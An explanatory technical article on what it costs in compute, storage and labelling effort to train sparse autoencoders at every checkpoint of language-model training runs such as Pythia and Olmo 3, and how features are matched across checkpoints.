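# The cost of applying interpretability tools at every checkpoint of a training run

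## What does it mean to look inside a model at every checkpoint?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers inside it as well as the text it produces. Most of this research is on finished models, but some follows a single model through training. That means running the same tools many times, so the compute they need becomes a serious constraint.

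A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, also called parameters, which number in the millions or billions. Training adjusts them over many steps. At each step, the network makes predictions on a batch of text, and an algorithm measures the error and changes every weight slightly to reduce it. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at one step.

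Examining a model at every checkpoint can show when an ability appeared and what came before it, which the final weights don't record. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of several sizes on the same text in the same order and tested them throughout training. After about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through, the models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on questions whose terms were common in the training text. This correlation was absent at earlier checkpoints and barely present in the smaller models.

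That experiment needed only the models' answers. To find out when something forms inside a model, researchers have to examine the internals of each checkpoint, which they have done much less often. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers have mostly applied the newer interpretability tools to fully trained models, so how features first emerge is still largely unexplored.

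### Activations and the tools that read them

Each layer of a language model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token and passes it to the next layer. The vector has 768 entries in the Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 4,096 in the one with 6.9 billion. The larger model has 32 layers, so it produces about 268 million numbers for a single passage of 2,048 tokens. All of these numbers change when the weights change, so a researcher has to run the text through each checkpoint to collect its activations, a step known as harvesting.

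The simplest tool for reading activations is the linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts a chosen label, such as "this token belongs to a French sentence". The researcher collects activations for tokens with known labels and fits a vector w and a number b so that w·x + b is positive for French tokens and negative for the rest, where x is the activation. If a probe does no better than chance at one checkpoint and well at a later one, the information became linearly readable between the two. A probe only tests for the label it was trained on, so a researcher who did not think to look for French would miss this change.

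Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do without labels. They respond to an awkward fact about neural networks, which is that single neurons often react to several unrelated kinds of text. One explanation is superposition: the model represents more features than its vector has entries, by giving each feature its own direction in space and tolerating directions that are not at right angles. The arrangement works only if few features are active at a time, since otherwise they interfere with each other. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, try to recover these directions with a small network that has one hidden layer:

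- encoder: c = ReLU(Mx + b)
- decoder: x̂ = Mᵀc = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …
- loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …)

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix M, adds a vector of biases b, and replaces every negative result with zero (the ReLU operation). The result is the sparse code c, a long list of mostly zeros. The decoder then adds up the rows of M, written f₁, f₂ and so on, each multiplied by its entry in the code. These rows form the dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, and the vector it contributes is its decoder direction. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, whose weight α the researcher sets. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of every row, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions to match, without making the code any sparser. Many later SAEs use separate encoder and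 decoder matrices but work on the same principle.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take an activation of three numbers, x = (2.2, 1.6, 0.5), and a dictionary of four features.

| Feature | Decoder direction | Direction · x | Bias | Entry in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.2 | −1.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.6 | −0.6 | 2.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.56 | 0 | 0 |

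Two features are active, and together they rebuild the activation as 1.0 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.2, 1.6, 0). The first two numbers are exact but the third is missing, which gives a squared error of 0.25. With α = 1, the loss is 0.25 + 3.0 = 3.25. Switching on feature 3 at strength 0.5 would remove the error but raise the loss to 3.5, so training leaves it off. Real dictionaries are much bigger, and the penalties are usually much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues used α = 0.00086 for one set of dictionaries, and the largest dictionary that Ge and colleagues fitted to the 160-million-parameter Pythia model has 98,304 features for an activation of 768 numbers.

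Researchers judge a dictionary mainly by its L0 and its explained variance. L0 is the average number of features active per token, so lower means sparser. The toy token has two active features. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the total squared error divided by the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. If the mean activation were zero, the toy token's explained variance would be 1 − 0.25/7.65, or about 97%. Using more features per token makes activations easier to reconstruct, so a high explained variance means little without the L0. Ge and colleagues therefore plot one against the other.

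Neither figure measures whether a human can interpret a feature. Cunningham and colleagues tested that separately. They had GPT-4 describe each feature from sample texts that activate it, then had a language model use the description to predict the feature's activity on other texts. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Of the first five features in one dictionary, the one described as covering the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning the predictions were slightly anticorrelated with the feature's actual activity. Ideally each feature corresponds to one readable concept, but in practice only some do.

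An SAE will produce a dictionary even for an untrained model. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that features responding to one specific token are already present at step 0, when the weights are still random. Even a random network gives different tokens different vectors, so a feature's presence in an early dictionary is, alone, poor evidence that training put it there.

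*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) extended the SAE to several layers or models with the crosscoder, which has one shared set of features but a separate encoder and decoder for each layer or model. Ge and colleagues instead gave the crosscoder a separate encoder and decoder for each checkpoint, so that the same feature can be followed through training.

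### Models that come with their history

All of this requires that somebody saved the checkpoints and published them. The series that researchers use most is Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. It has eight sizes of model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. They saved 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models, with one at step 0, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and 143 at every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the later checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart in a run of roughly 300 billion. There are also nine reruns from other random starting points, such as EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1*, for each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Each rerun has 154 checkpoints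 as well, which adds about 7,000 in total.

The schedule is densest at the very start and thins out around step 1,000, when, Ge and colleagues report, most of the features created in training begin to form. The saved steps on either side of that are 512 and 2,000, and no tool can date the change more precisely than the checkpoints allow.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) saved far more often, on smaller models. Stanford CRFM (2021) trained five copies each of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 Medium (355 million) from different random seeds for 400,000 steps and generated 610 checkpoints per model. The collection came to 22 terabytes, about 3.6 gigabytes per checkpoint, and at first the group put only a small subset online and offered the rest on request. Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* now points to the checkpoints on the Hugging Face Hub, a public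 site for sharing models. Xu and colleagues, looking for models to study, counted 609 per model there, and they made a similar count for the other main families:

| Series | Parameters | Intermediate checkpoints, as Xu and colleagues count them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 154 |
| CRFM GPT-2 | 124M, 355M | 609 |
| Amber | 7B | 360 |
| Crystal | 7B | 143 |
| BLOOM | 176B | 21 |
| OLMo | 1B, 7B | about 1,454 |
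| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B | about 964 |
| OPT | 125M to 175B | on request, to selected researchers |
| Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 | 0.6B to 405B | none |

The biggest addition since then is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe models of 7 and 32 billion parameters in *Olmo 3*, and publish the intermediate checkpoints of every training stage along with the data. The model card, Ai2's *Olmo 3 1125 32B*, gives 5.93 trillion training tokens for the smaller model and 5.50 trillion for the larger, more than 18 times as many as Pythia's, but no total number of checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists the Olmo 3 checkpoints it used. Its list for the first stage ends at step 1,413,814 and includes several consecutive entries exactly 1,000 steps apart. If Ai2 saved at that interval throughout,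 the first stage alone has about 1,400 checkpoints. The later stages have gaps. For one instruction-following version, Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct*, a fault in saving left only the final few checkpoints to release.

A model can have many released checkpoints but none from an important part of training. According to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), the first available checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 comes after a billion training tokens. Pythia reaches that point at about step 512, so OLMo 2 has no checkpoints from the period covered by Pythia's first eleven. Newer releases also vary in which checkpoints they include. The release described in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) has checkpoints "from every major training stage" of a 16-billion-parameter model. If that means one checkpoint per stage, researchers can see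 what each stage changed but not the order in which those changes happened.

These projects are still the exception. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, notes that the Olmo series includes training data and checkpoints, which most open-weight models do not. Ettinger and colleagues also distinguish open-weight models, whose makers publish the final weights, from fully open ones. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) needed larger models with fairly dense checkpoints and had to choose from OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Amber, Crystal and Pythia. Research on how features form has covered an even narrower range of models, all small by present standards. Xu and colleagues studied models with between 124 million and 1.4 billion parameters, partly because the software they used supported only two of the series, and Ge and colleagues went up to 6.9 billion.

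### One model, 154 dictionaries

Training an SAE for one layer of one Pythia model at every checkpoint requires harvesting activations 154 times and training 154 dictionaries, while a study of the finished model needs one of each. The compute grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints unless something can be reused from one to the next, and adding a second layer doubles it. Ge and colleagues studied a single middle layer in each of their two models, and used only 32 of the 154 checkpoints to limit training compute. Xu and colleagues call considerably larger models computationally prohibitive because of the number of checkpoints to process.

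Training a new SAE at every checkpoint brings a second problem, which is that features are hard to match across checkpoints. Swapping features 1 and 2 in the toy dictionary above, along with their biases, would leave every reconstruction and loss unchanged. The training objective doesn't fix the order of features, which Cunningham and colleagues call arbitrary. Since each SAE normally starts from random weights, feature 4,017 at step 10,000 has no particular relation to feature 4,017 at step 11,000. Sorting the features afterwards may not be enough, because two SAE training runs may not learn the same features. Lindsey and colleagues expect this randomness to hamper attempts to group matching features from separate SAEs trained on different layers of one model. It also affects SAEs trained on different checkpoints, where the model itself has changed as well. If a feature is missing from the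 later dictionary, the model may have lost it, or the second SAE may have divided up the same activations differently.

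## Where does the compute go, and can it exceed the original training run?

Fitting a separate dictionary at each checkpoint requires two large computations: running the model over text to collect activations, and training the dictionaries on those activations. A few published settings are enough to estimate the compute for both and compare the total with that of pretraining, the long stage in which a model learns to predict general text. Pretraining is the only training the Pythia models received.

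### Counting the operations

In the forward pass, a model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running total, which takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token. Training takes about three times as many FLOP per token because it adds a backward pass, which calculates how the error depends on each layer's inputs and on its weights. Each of these two calculations takes about as many FLOP as the forward pass. Pretraining a model with N parameters on T tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × T FLOP.

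Harvesting activations takes only a forward pass, which uses about 2N FLOP per token. One pass computes every layer's activations, so recording all twelve layers of a small model takes no more passes than recording one.

An SAE with F features, reading an activation of d numbers, has an encoder with d × F weights and a decoder of the same size. Since researchers have to train it, each of these 2 × d × F weights costs about six FLOP per token, or 12 × d × F in total. Each layer needs its own SAE. Most layers get several, because the weight on the sparsity penalty does not set the L0 directly, and researchers often want to compare a sparser dictionary with a denser one. Putting this together gives:

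- analysis ≈ K × Tₛ × (2N + 12 × d × F × L × S)
- pretraining ≈ 6 × N × T

| Symbol | Meaning | Pythia-160M | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | checkpoints analysed | up to 154 | up to 154 |
| L | layers analysed | up to 12 | up to 32 |
| S | sparsity settings per layer | 1 or more | 1 or more |
| Tₛ | tokens harvested per checkpoint | 800 million | 800 million |
| T | tokens in pretraining | 300 billion | 300 billion |
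| N | parameters | 160 million | 6.9 billion |
| d | numbers in an activation | 768 | 4,096 |
| F | features in a dictionary | 6,144 to 98,304 | 32,768 |

The values of Tₛ and F are those Ge and colleagues used. The totals below are estimates from putting settings like these into the two expressions, and none of the researchers named here has measured them.

A published timing provides a check on the dictionary term. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), which describes a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports that a training step for an SAE with 131,072 features took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, running at 50.8% of their peak speed. Each batch held 4,096 activations. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, whose activations have 3,584 numbers, the formula gives 12 × 3,584 × 131,072 × 4,096, or about 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per step. With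 a peak of about 123 trillion FLOP per second per chip, the eight chips would be running at 52% of peak, close to the reported 50.8%.

The formula simplifies the language model more than the SAE. It leaves out the computation attention layers use to compare tokens with one another, which a parameter count does not capture. This omission understates the compute for pretraining and so overstates the dictionaries' compute relative to it. Counting every parameter has the opposite effect, because the input embedding table is a lookup and needs almost no arithmetic. Biderman and colleagues list only 85 million parameters of Pythia-160M outside its two embedding tables, which turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into predictions. Adding the output table brings the count to about 123 million. Using that number instead of 160 million raises the ratios for this model by between a quarter and a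 third. For Pythia-6.9B, the change is only about 3%.

### Pythia in numbers

At each checkpoint of Pythia-160M, harvesting activations takes 320 million FLOP per token. Training an SAE with 24,576 features takes another 226 million, and training one with 98,304 features takes 906 million. The larger SAE has 151 million weights, nearly as many as Pythia-160M itself. Training an SAE of that size for each of the twelve layers means training 1.8 billion weights per checkpoint.

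The table applies the formula to six designs. The first, second and fourth use the same numbers of checkpoints, layers and features as Ge and colleagues, but with a separate SAE for every checkpoint. Ge and colleagues mainly trained crosscoders instead.

| Model | Checkpoints | Layers | Features | Sparsity settings | FLOP | Share for harvesting | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
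| 160M | 32 | 1 | 98,304 | 1 | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | 26% | 11% |
| 160M | 32 | 12 | 24,576 | 1 | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 11% | 27% |
| 160M | 154 | 12 | 98,304 | 1 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 3% | 4.8 times |
| 6.9B | 32 | 1 | 32,768 | 1 | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 90% | 3.2% |
| 6.9B | 154 | 32 | 32,768 | 1 | 8.1 × 10²¹ | 21% | 65% |
| 6.9B | 154 | 32 | 32,768 | 5 | 3.3 × 10²² | 5% | 2.7 times |

The analysis can take more compute than the original training run, and for the small model, Pythia-160M, it takes far more. Training the model meant fitting 160 million weights to 300 billion tokens. Training a 98,304-feature SAE on every layer means fitting 1.8 billion weights to 800 million tokens, and this is repeated for each of the 154 checkpoints. In total, the SAEs train on less than half as many tokens as the model did, but they have more than eleven times as many weights.

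Studying one middle layer of the large model takes very little compute by comparison, and most of it goes to harvesting. Even the 3.2% in the table is too high for a middle layer, because the researcher can stop each forward pass at that layer. Stopping halfway through Pythia-6.9B lowers the figure to about 1.8%.

A small percentage of pretraining compute can still be a large amount. The single-layer study of Pythia-6.9B uses 3.2% as much compute as the model's pretraining and the twelve-layer study of Pythia-160M uses 27%, but the Pythia-6.9B study takes five times as many FLOP. The percentage is therefore little help in judging whether a university group can afford a study, because EleutherAI paid for the pretraining and the group has to pay for the analysis.

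### Why the large model looks cheap

The parameter counts that Biderman and colleagues give imply that one layer of a Pythia model of width d has about 12d² weights, or about 201 million for Pythia-6.9B. An SAE with F features has 2dF weights, so it is bigger than the layer it reads when F is more than 6d. The 32,768-feature SAE on Pythia-6.9B has F = 8d, which makes it a third bigger than its layer. The 98,304-feature SAE on Pythia-160M has F = 128d, which makes it about 21 times as big as its layer.

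If researchers cover every layer, the compute required relative to pretraining hardly depends on the model's size, because the dictionaries have F/(6d) times as many weights as the model for each sparsity setting. The Pythia-6.9B study used little compute because it covered one layer out of 32, with a dictionary that is narrow relative to the width of the activations. Widening that dictionary to 128 times d, as for the small model, would give it 524,288 features. Covering one layer at 32 checkpoints would then take about 8% of the compute used for pretraining, and covering all 32 layers at all 154 checkpoints would take about 8 times as much compute as pretraining.

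The narrow dictionary also gives a less complete picture. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a series of OpenAI models of increasing size that share GPT-4's design. With the number of active features per token held constant, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. Similarly, Ge and colleagues found that their features occupied a smaller share of the activation space in Pythia-6.9B, which they think is probably because 32,768 features were too few. A fixed dictionary size therefore understates the compute needed to examine a large model as thoroughly as a small one.

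The formula treats Tₛ, the number of training tokens, as a constant, but larger dictionaries need more tokens to converge. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs before its error stops improving grew roughly as F to the power 0.6 for GPT-2 Small and 0.65 for GPT-4. Compute per token also grows in proportion to F, so the compute to convergence grows as about F to the power 1.6. Ge and colleagues trained dictionaries of 6,144 to 98,304 features on Pythia-160M. Across that range, compute per token grows 16 times and, if those exponents hold, the number of tokens needed grows five to six times. They trained every dictionary on 800 million tokens, so the largest may be further from convergence than the smallest, although the largest still reconstructed activations better at a given L0.

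Other researchers have chosen very different token budgets:

- *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used 400 million tokens for dictionaries of 16,384 features on the middle layers of models with about a billion parameters, including Pythia. At that rate, a separate SAE for one layer of Pythia-1B costs about 0.05% of pretraining per checkpoint, and all 154 come to about 8%.
- Lieberum and colleagues gave each SAE 4 billion tokens if it had about 16,000 features, 16 billion if it had about a million, and 8 billion in between. This is a fourfold increase for a 64-fold increase in width, much less than the exponents of Gao and colleagues would suggest.

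Harvesting activations alone can take more compute than pretraining when the token budget is as large as Gemma Scope's. A forward pass takes a third as much compute per token as a training step, so harvesting matches pretraining once the tokens harvested across all checkpoints (K × Tₛ) reach three times the pretraining tokens (3 × T). For Pythia's 154 checkpoints, that happens at about 5.8 billion tokens per checkpoint. At 8 billion tokens per checkpoint, harvesting would take 1.4 times as much compute as pretraining for every size of Pythia model, not counting dictionary training.

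Longer pretraining lowers the ratio of analysis compute to pretraining compute, because the analysis stays the same size while the training run grows. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens, nearly 20 times as many as Pythia. Suppose its first stage has about 1,400 checkpoints, as the known step numbers suggest, and a researcher harvests activations from 800 million tokens at each. Covering every layer with one SAE eight times as wide as the activation would take about 29% as much compute as pretraining. With SAEs 32 times as wide, it would take about as much as pretraining. Even the 29% is about 7.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about six times the compute used to pretrain Pythia-6.9B.

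### Keeping the activations or recomputing them

The formula includes the compute for harvesting activations only once per checkpoint, however many dictionaries the researcher trains. This is correct only if all the dictionaries share the same forward passes, which requires either saving the activations to disk or training all the dictionaries together while the model runs.

Sharing model runs across SAEs saves a lot of compute for large models. For SAEs on 32 layers of Pythia-6.9B at 154 checkpoints, running the model separately for each SAE would raise the compute from 65% of pretraining to about 4.9 times pretraining. Stopping each run at the SAE's layer would reduce this to about 2.8 times, still more than four times the compute needed with sharing.

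Saving the activations to disk means storing d numbers per token per layer, at two bytes per number in 16-bit precision. For 800 million tokens, this comes to 1.2 terabytes (TB) per layer per checkpoint for Pythia-160M and 6.6 TB for Pythia-6.9B.

| Activations from 800 million tokens at 16 bits | Pythia-160M | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one checkpoint | 1.2 TB | 6.6 TB |
| One layer, 32 checkpoints | 39 TB | 210 TB |
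| One layer, 154 checkpoints | 189 TB | 1,009 TB |
| Every layer, 154 checkpoints | 2,271 TB | 32,296 TB |

The weights of all 154 Pythia-6.9B checkpoints take about 2.1 TB at 16 bits, a third of the storage needed for one layer's activations at a single checkpoint.

Saved activations can take up much more space than the raw numbers. *Example setups of Llamascopium*, a guide to software for training SAEs, puts the storage for 800 million tokens from one layer of Pythia-160M at about 6 TB, five times the figure above. Part of the gap may come from precision, since 32-bit numbers would take 2.5 TB. The guide also has users save the activations twice, as single vectors for training and grouped by passage for analysis. Two 32-bit copies would take 4.9 TB, though this explanation of the extra space is a guess. At 6 TB each, 32 checkpoints would fill 192 TB.

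Lieberum and colleagues found that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. The saving depends on reusing the activations, which they did because they wanted to try new sparsity settings and retrain SAEs at any time without rerunning the model. They expect generating activations on the fly to be the better choice when disk space has a hard limit, the disks are too slow, or researchers know the exact settings in advance.

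A checkpoint study can meet that last condition. A researcher can tune the settings at a few checkpoints, fix them, and then harvest activations from the rest on the fly, training all the dictionaries for a checkpoint together. Or they can save one checkpoint's activations, train its dictionaries and delete the files before moving on. For Pythia-6.9B, peak storage would then be 6.6 TB per layer instead of about 1,000 TB. Deleting the files between checkpoints doesn't work for a crosscoder, which needs the activations of all its checkpoints for the same token at once. Ge and colleagues read theirs from disk and warn that training large crosscoders takes substantial disk space.

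Reading stored activations back can also slow training. SAEs have only two layers of weights, so each training step is short and uses a lot of data. Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than 1 gibibyte per second to keep a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B supplied. At that speed, reading one layer's activations takes 1.7 hours for one checkpoint of Pythia-6.9B and 11 days for all 154. Several SAEs can share the same stream, and Lieberum and colleagues built servers that passed each block of data to several training jobs. They found that with small SAEs, moving data onto the chip took longer than the training step. A FLOP count will therefore underestimate how long small SAEs take to train.

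### What dictionaries for finished models have cost

Gemma Scope is the best-documented case, though it covers only finished models. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and at selected layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 if each sparsity setting counts separately. The project used more than 20% as much compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, and saved about 20 pebibytes (22,500 TB) of activations.

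Google DeepMind (2024) says the same work took about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute that produced labels for distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). This agrees with the figure of 20% of GPT-3's training compute. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so 6 × N × T, where N is parameters and T is training tokens, gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²². Gemma 2 9B trained on 8 trillion tokens, which gives 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and 15% of that is 6.5 × 10²². The formula for the compute this work used gives a similar total, about 5.9 × 10²² FLOP, when applied to the widths, layers and token budgets that Lieberum and colleagues list, with five sparsity settings for each. Less than 2% of this goes to harvesting activations.

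About three-quarters of the estimated compute went to the dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, so training just those at nine or ten checkpoints would take as much compute as pretraining the model. They cover three places per layer and five sparsity settings, with up to 16 billion tokens per SAE, which is much more thorough than any checkpoint study has attempted. Google has not released intermediate checkpoints of Gemma 2, but the estimate shows how quickly compute would grow if researchers wanted the same level of detail throughout training as they now have for some finished models.

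Google's next collection, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer of the five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has twelve SAEs per layer, one for each combination of three places in the layer, two widths and two sparsity settings. It also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict part of a layer's output from its input, and a second version of everything for the instruction-tuned models. Google DeepMind (2025) puts the storage at about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much as for the first collection, and the number of trained parameters at over a trillion.

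McDougall and colleagues found dictionaries that span several layers much harder to scale. If features can write to every later layer, the decoder needs weights for every pair of layers, and the number of FLOP grows with the square of the number of layers. Computing only the active features reduced this growth to roughly linear, but the number of weights still grew with the square. They trained dictionaries spanning all layers only for the models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, and used crosscoders over four layers for the larger ones. The size of a dictionary that spans checkpoints instead of layers would also depend on how its encoders and decoders are arranged.

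Among single SAEs with published settings, one that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 may have taken the most compute. It has 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens, for one layer of one finished model. OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4's activations, but the formula gives about 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP for every 1,000 numbers in each activation vector. Even if each vector had only 2,000 numbers, training this SAE would have taken more compute than pretraining Pythia-6.9B.

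Even a dictionary of that size loses much of what the model computes. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one pretrained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Some of the compute in large dictionaries also goes to dead features, which Gao and colleagues define as features that have not been active for 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of features could go dead without preventive steps, and they point to an earlier dictionary in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive. Starting the encoder as a mirror image of the decoder and adding a second loss term that makes use of dead features reduced the dead share to 7% in their largest SAE. Under the formula, a dead feature takes as much compute as a live one. At 90% dead, a dictionary that takes the compute of 98,304 features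 would provide fewer than 10,000 live ones.

### Labelling the features

None of these figures covers finding out what the features mean, a job that researchers mostly hand to another language model.

Ge and colleagues labelled only 100 features, to test whether complicated features form later in training than simple ones. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly, with about 100 tokens around the strongest point in each, and the model summarised the feature and rated its complexity from 1 to 5. The ratings had a modest correlation of 0.31 with the time at which features peaked (p = 0.002). A random sample is enough for a question about features in general, but a researcher looking for the checkpoint at which one particular concept appeared may have to label the whole dictionary.

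Describing the features with a labelling model can take more compute than any other step of the analysis when the model being studied is small and the dictionaries are wide. Ten passages of 100 tokens make about 1,000 tokens per feature, not counting instructions. The labelling model would therefore read about 98 million tokens for one dictionary with 98,304 features, and about 15 billion for one such dictionary at each of Pythia-160M's 154 checkpoints. With 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, it would use about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to read them. That is 84% of the compute used to pretrain Pythia-160M, and more than the 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for harvesting the activations and training the dictionaries. A labelling model ten times as large would use ten times as much.

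Checking the explanations against other texts, as Cunningham and colleagues did, takes additional compute. McDougall and colleagues had a language model write the explanation and then pick out the passages on which the feature would activate. Gao and colleagues considered it extremely expensive to check with GPT-4 whether an explanation also covers texts that leave the feature inactive. They instead used a cheaper method that describes a feature as a set of short token patterns with wildcards, which can express much less than an English sentence.

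People are even slower. At one minute per feature, the 100 features that Ge and colleagues sampled would take a person less than two hours. One dictionary of 98,304 features would take about 1,600 hours, or 41 working weeks, and all 154 dictionaries would take more than a century of full-time work.

A label also applies only to the dictionary it came from. Unless researchers can match features across dictionaries, they have to label every dictionary from scratch.

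## If every checkpoint gets its own dictionary, how are features matched across time?

Researchers who train a separate dictionary at each checkpoint can avoid matching features if they compare whole dictionaries rather than individual features. Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) did this in *How LLMs Learn* with a Japanese and English model of 1.8 billion parameters. They trained a new SAE on the same middle layer at each of six checkpoints, at steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240. Each SAE had 32,768 features, with 32 active per token, and took about an hour to train on two A100 GPUs.

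They then sorted the features into categories and compared each category's share across checkpoints. A feature counted as English or Japanese if at least 90% of the texts that activated it were in that language, and as mixed otherwise. For the first 100 features of each dictionary, the researchers also judged by hand whether the feature responded to a single token, a concept or nothing recognisable. Early features were mostly mixed because they responded to unrelated tokens. English and Japanese features became more common in the middle of training. Towards the end, the mixed share rose again because features responded to the same meaning in both languages. Features for single tokens also became common before features for concepts.

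Inaba and colleagues conclude that the model learned each language separately before connecting them. The shares support that conclusion for the overall mix of features, but they don't show that any particular English feature became bilingual, since it could have disappeared while an unrelated bilingual feature formed. The hand-sorted shares are also rough, since a share of 30% in a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

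Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, followed individual features through training with a single dictionary. They trained an SAE on the last checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model (step 143,000) and ran it on activations from 25 checkpoints, so each feature had the same index at every checkpoint. The dictionary was small, with 512 features and one active at a time, and they applied it only to the activation at the last token of each of 26,074 exam questions. Fewer than 3% of the concepts they tracked were active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% were active at the end. The share fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000. They suggest that the model was reorganising its features or learning less effectively for a while. Another possible explanation is that the dictionary fitted the activations at step 30,000 less well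 because it was trained on the last checkpoint.

A dictionary from the last checkpoint has no entry for a feature that the model formed early and later lost. Finding such a feature requires a dictionary from the period when it existed, and following it over time requires matching that dictionary's entries with those in the next checkpoint's dictionary.

### Matching by direction

The most common way to match features is to compare their decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each feature in one dictionary, the researcher finds the feature in the other dictionary with the highest cosine similarity and accepts the pair if the value reaches a cutoff, often 0.7.

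Suppose the dictionaries at steps 10,000 and 11,000 have three features each, A1 to A3 and B1 to B3. The table gives the cosine for every pair.

| | B1 (0.6, 0, 0.8) | B2 (0.8, 0.6, 0) | B3 (0, −0.28, 0.96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (1, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| A2 (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.36 | 0.96 | −0.22 |
| A3 (0, 0, 1) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.96 |

A1 and A2 both have B2 as their nearest neighbour, and A3 has B3. All three pairs are above the 0.7 threshold, so the match rate is 100%, and A1 and A2 appear to have merged. If we match backwards from step 11,000 instead, B1 and B3 both have A3 as their nearest neighbour, so A3 appears to have split.

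One-to-one assignment gives each feature exactly one partner, which rules out merging and splitting. The standard Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.52; the next-best pairing totals 2.12. A1 is matched with B1, at a cosine of only 0.60, because B2 is a better partner for A2. That pair misses the cutoff, so the match rate drops to 67% for the same two dictionaries.

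The choice between nearest-neighbour matching and one-to-one assignment matters less in real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the two methods matched essentially the same share of features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%, and preferred nearest neighbours because that method takes much less computation. For two dictionaries of 98,304 features on Pythia-160M, calculating every cosine takes about 1.5 × 10¹³ FLOP, roughly a fifty-thousandth of what it takes to train one of them on 800 million tokens. An exact one-to-one assignment can take time proportional to the cube of the number of features.

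*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) uses a version of one-to-one assignment to match features from layer to layer in Gemma 2, and the method could work equally well across checkpoints. It compares the dictionaries' weights without running text through the model. It minimises the squared difference between weights instead of using cosines, so the lengths of the vectors count as well as their angles. Each feature in the Gemma SAEs has a learned threshold and stays at zero unless its value exceeds that threshold. Balagansky and colleagues found that the thresholds grew along with the activations from layer to layer, so they multiplied each decoder vector by its feature's threshold and divided the encoder weights by the same number. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged but makes the lengths of the decoder vectors reflect the growth, and it improved the matches.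 The same adjustment might help across checkpoints if activations change in size during training.

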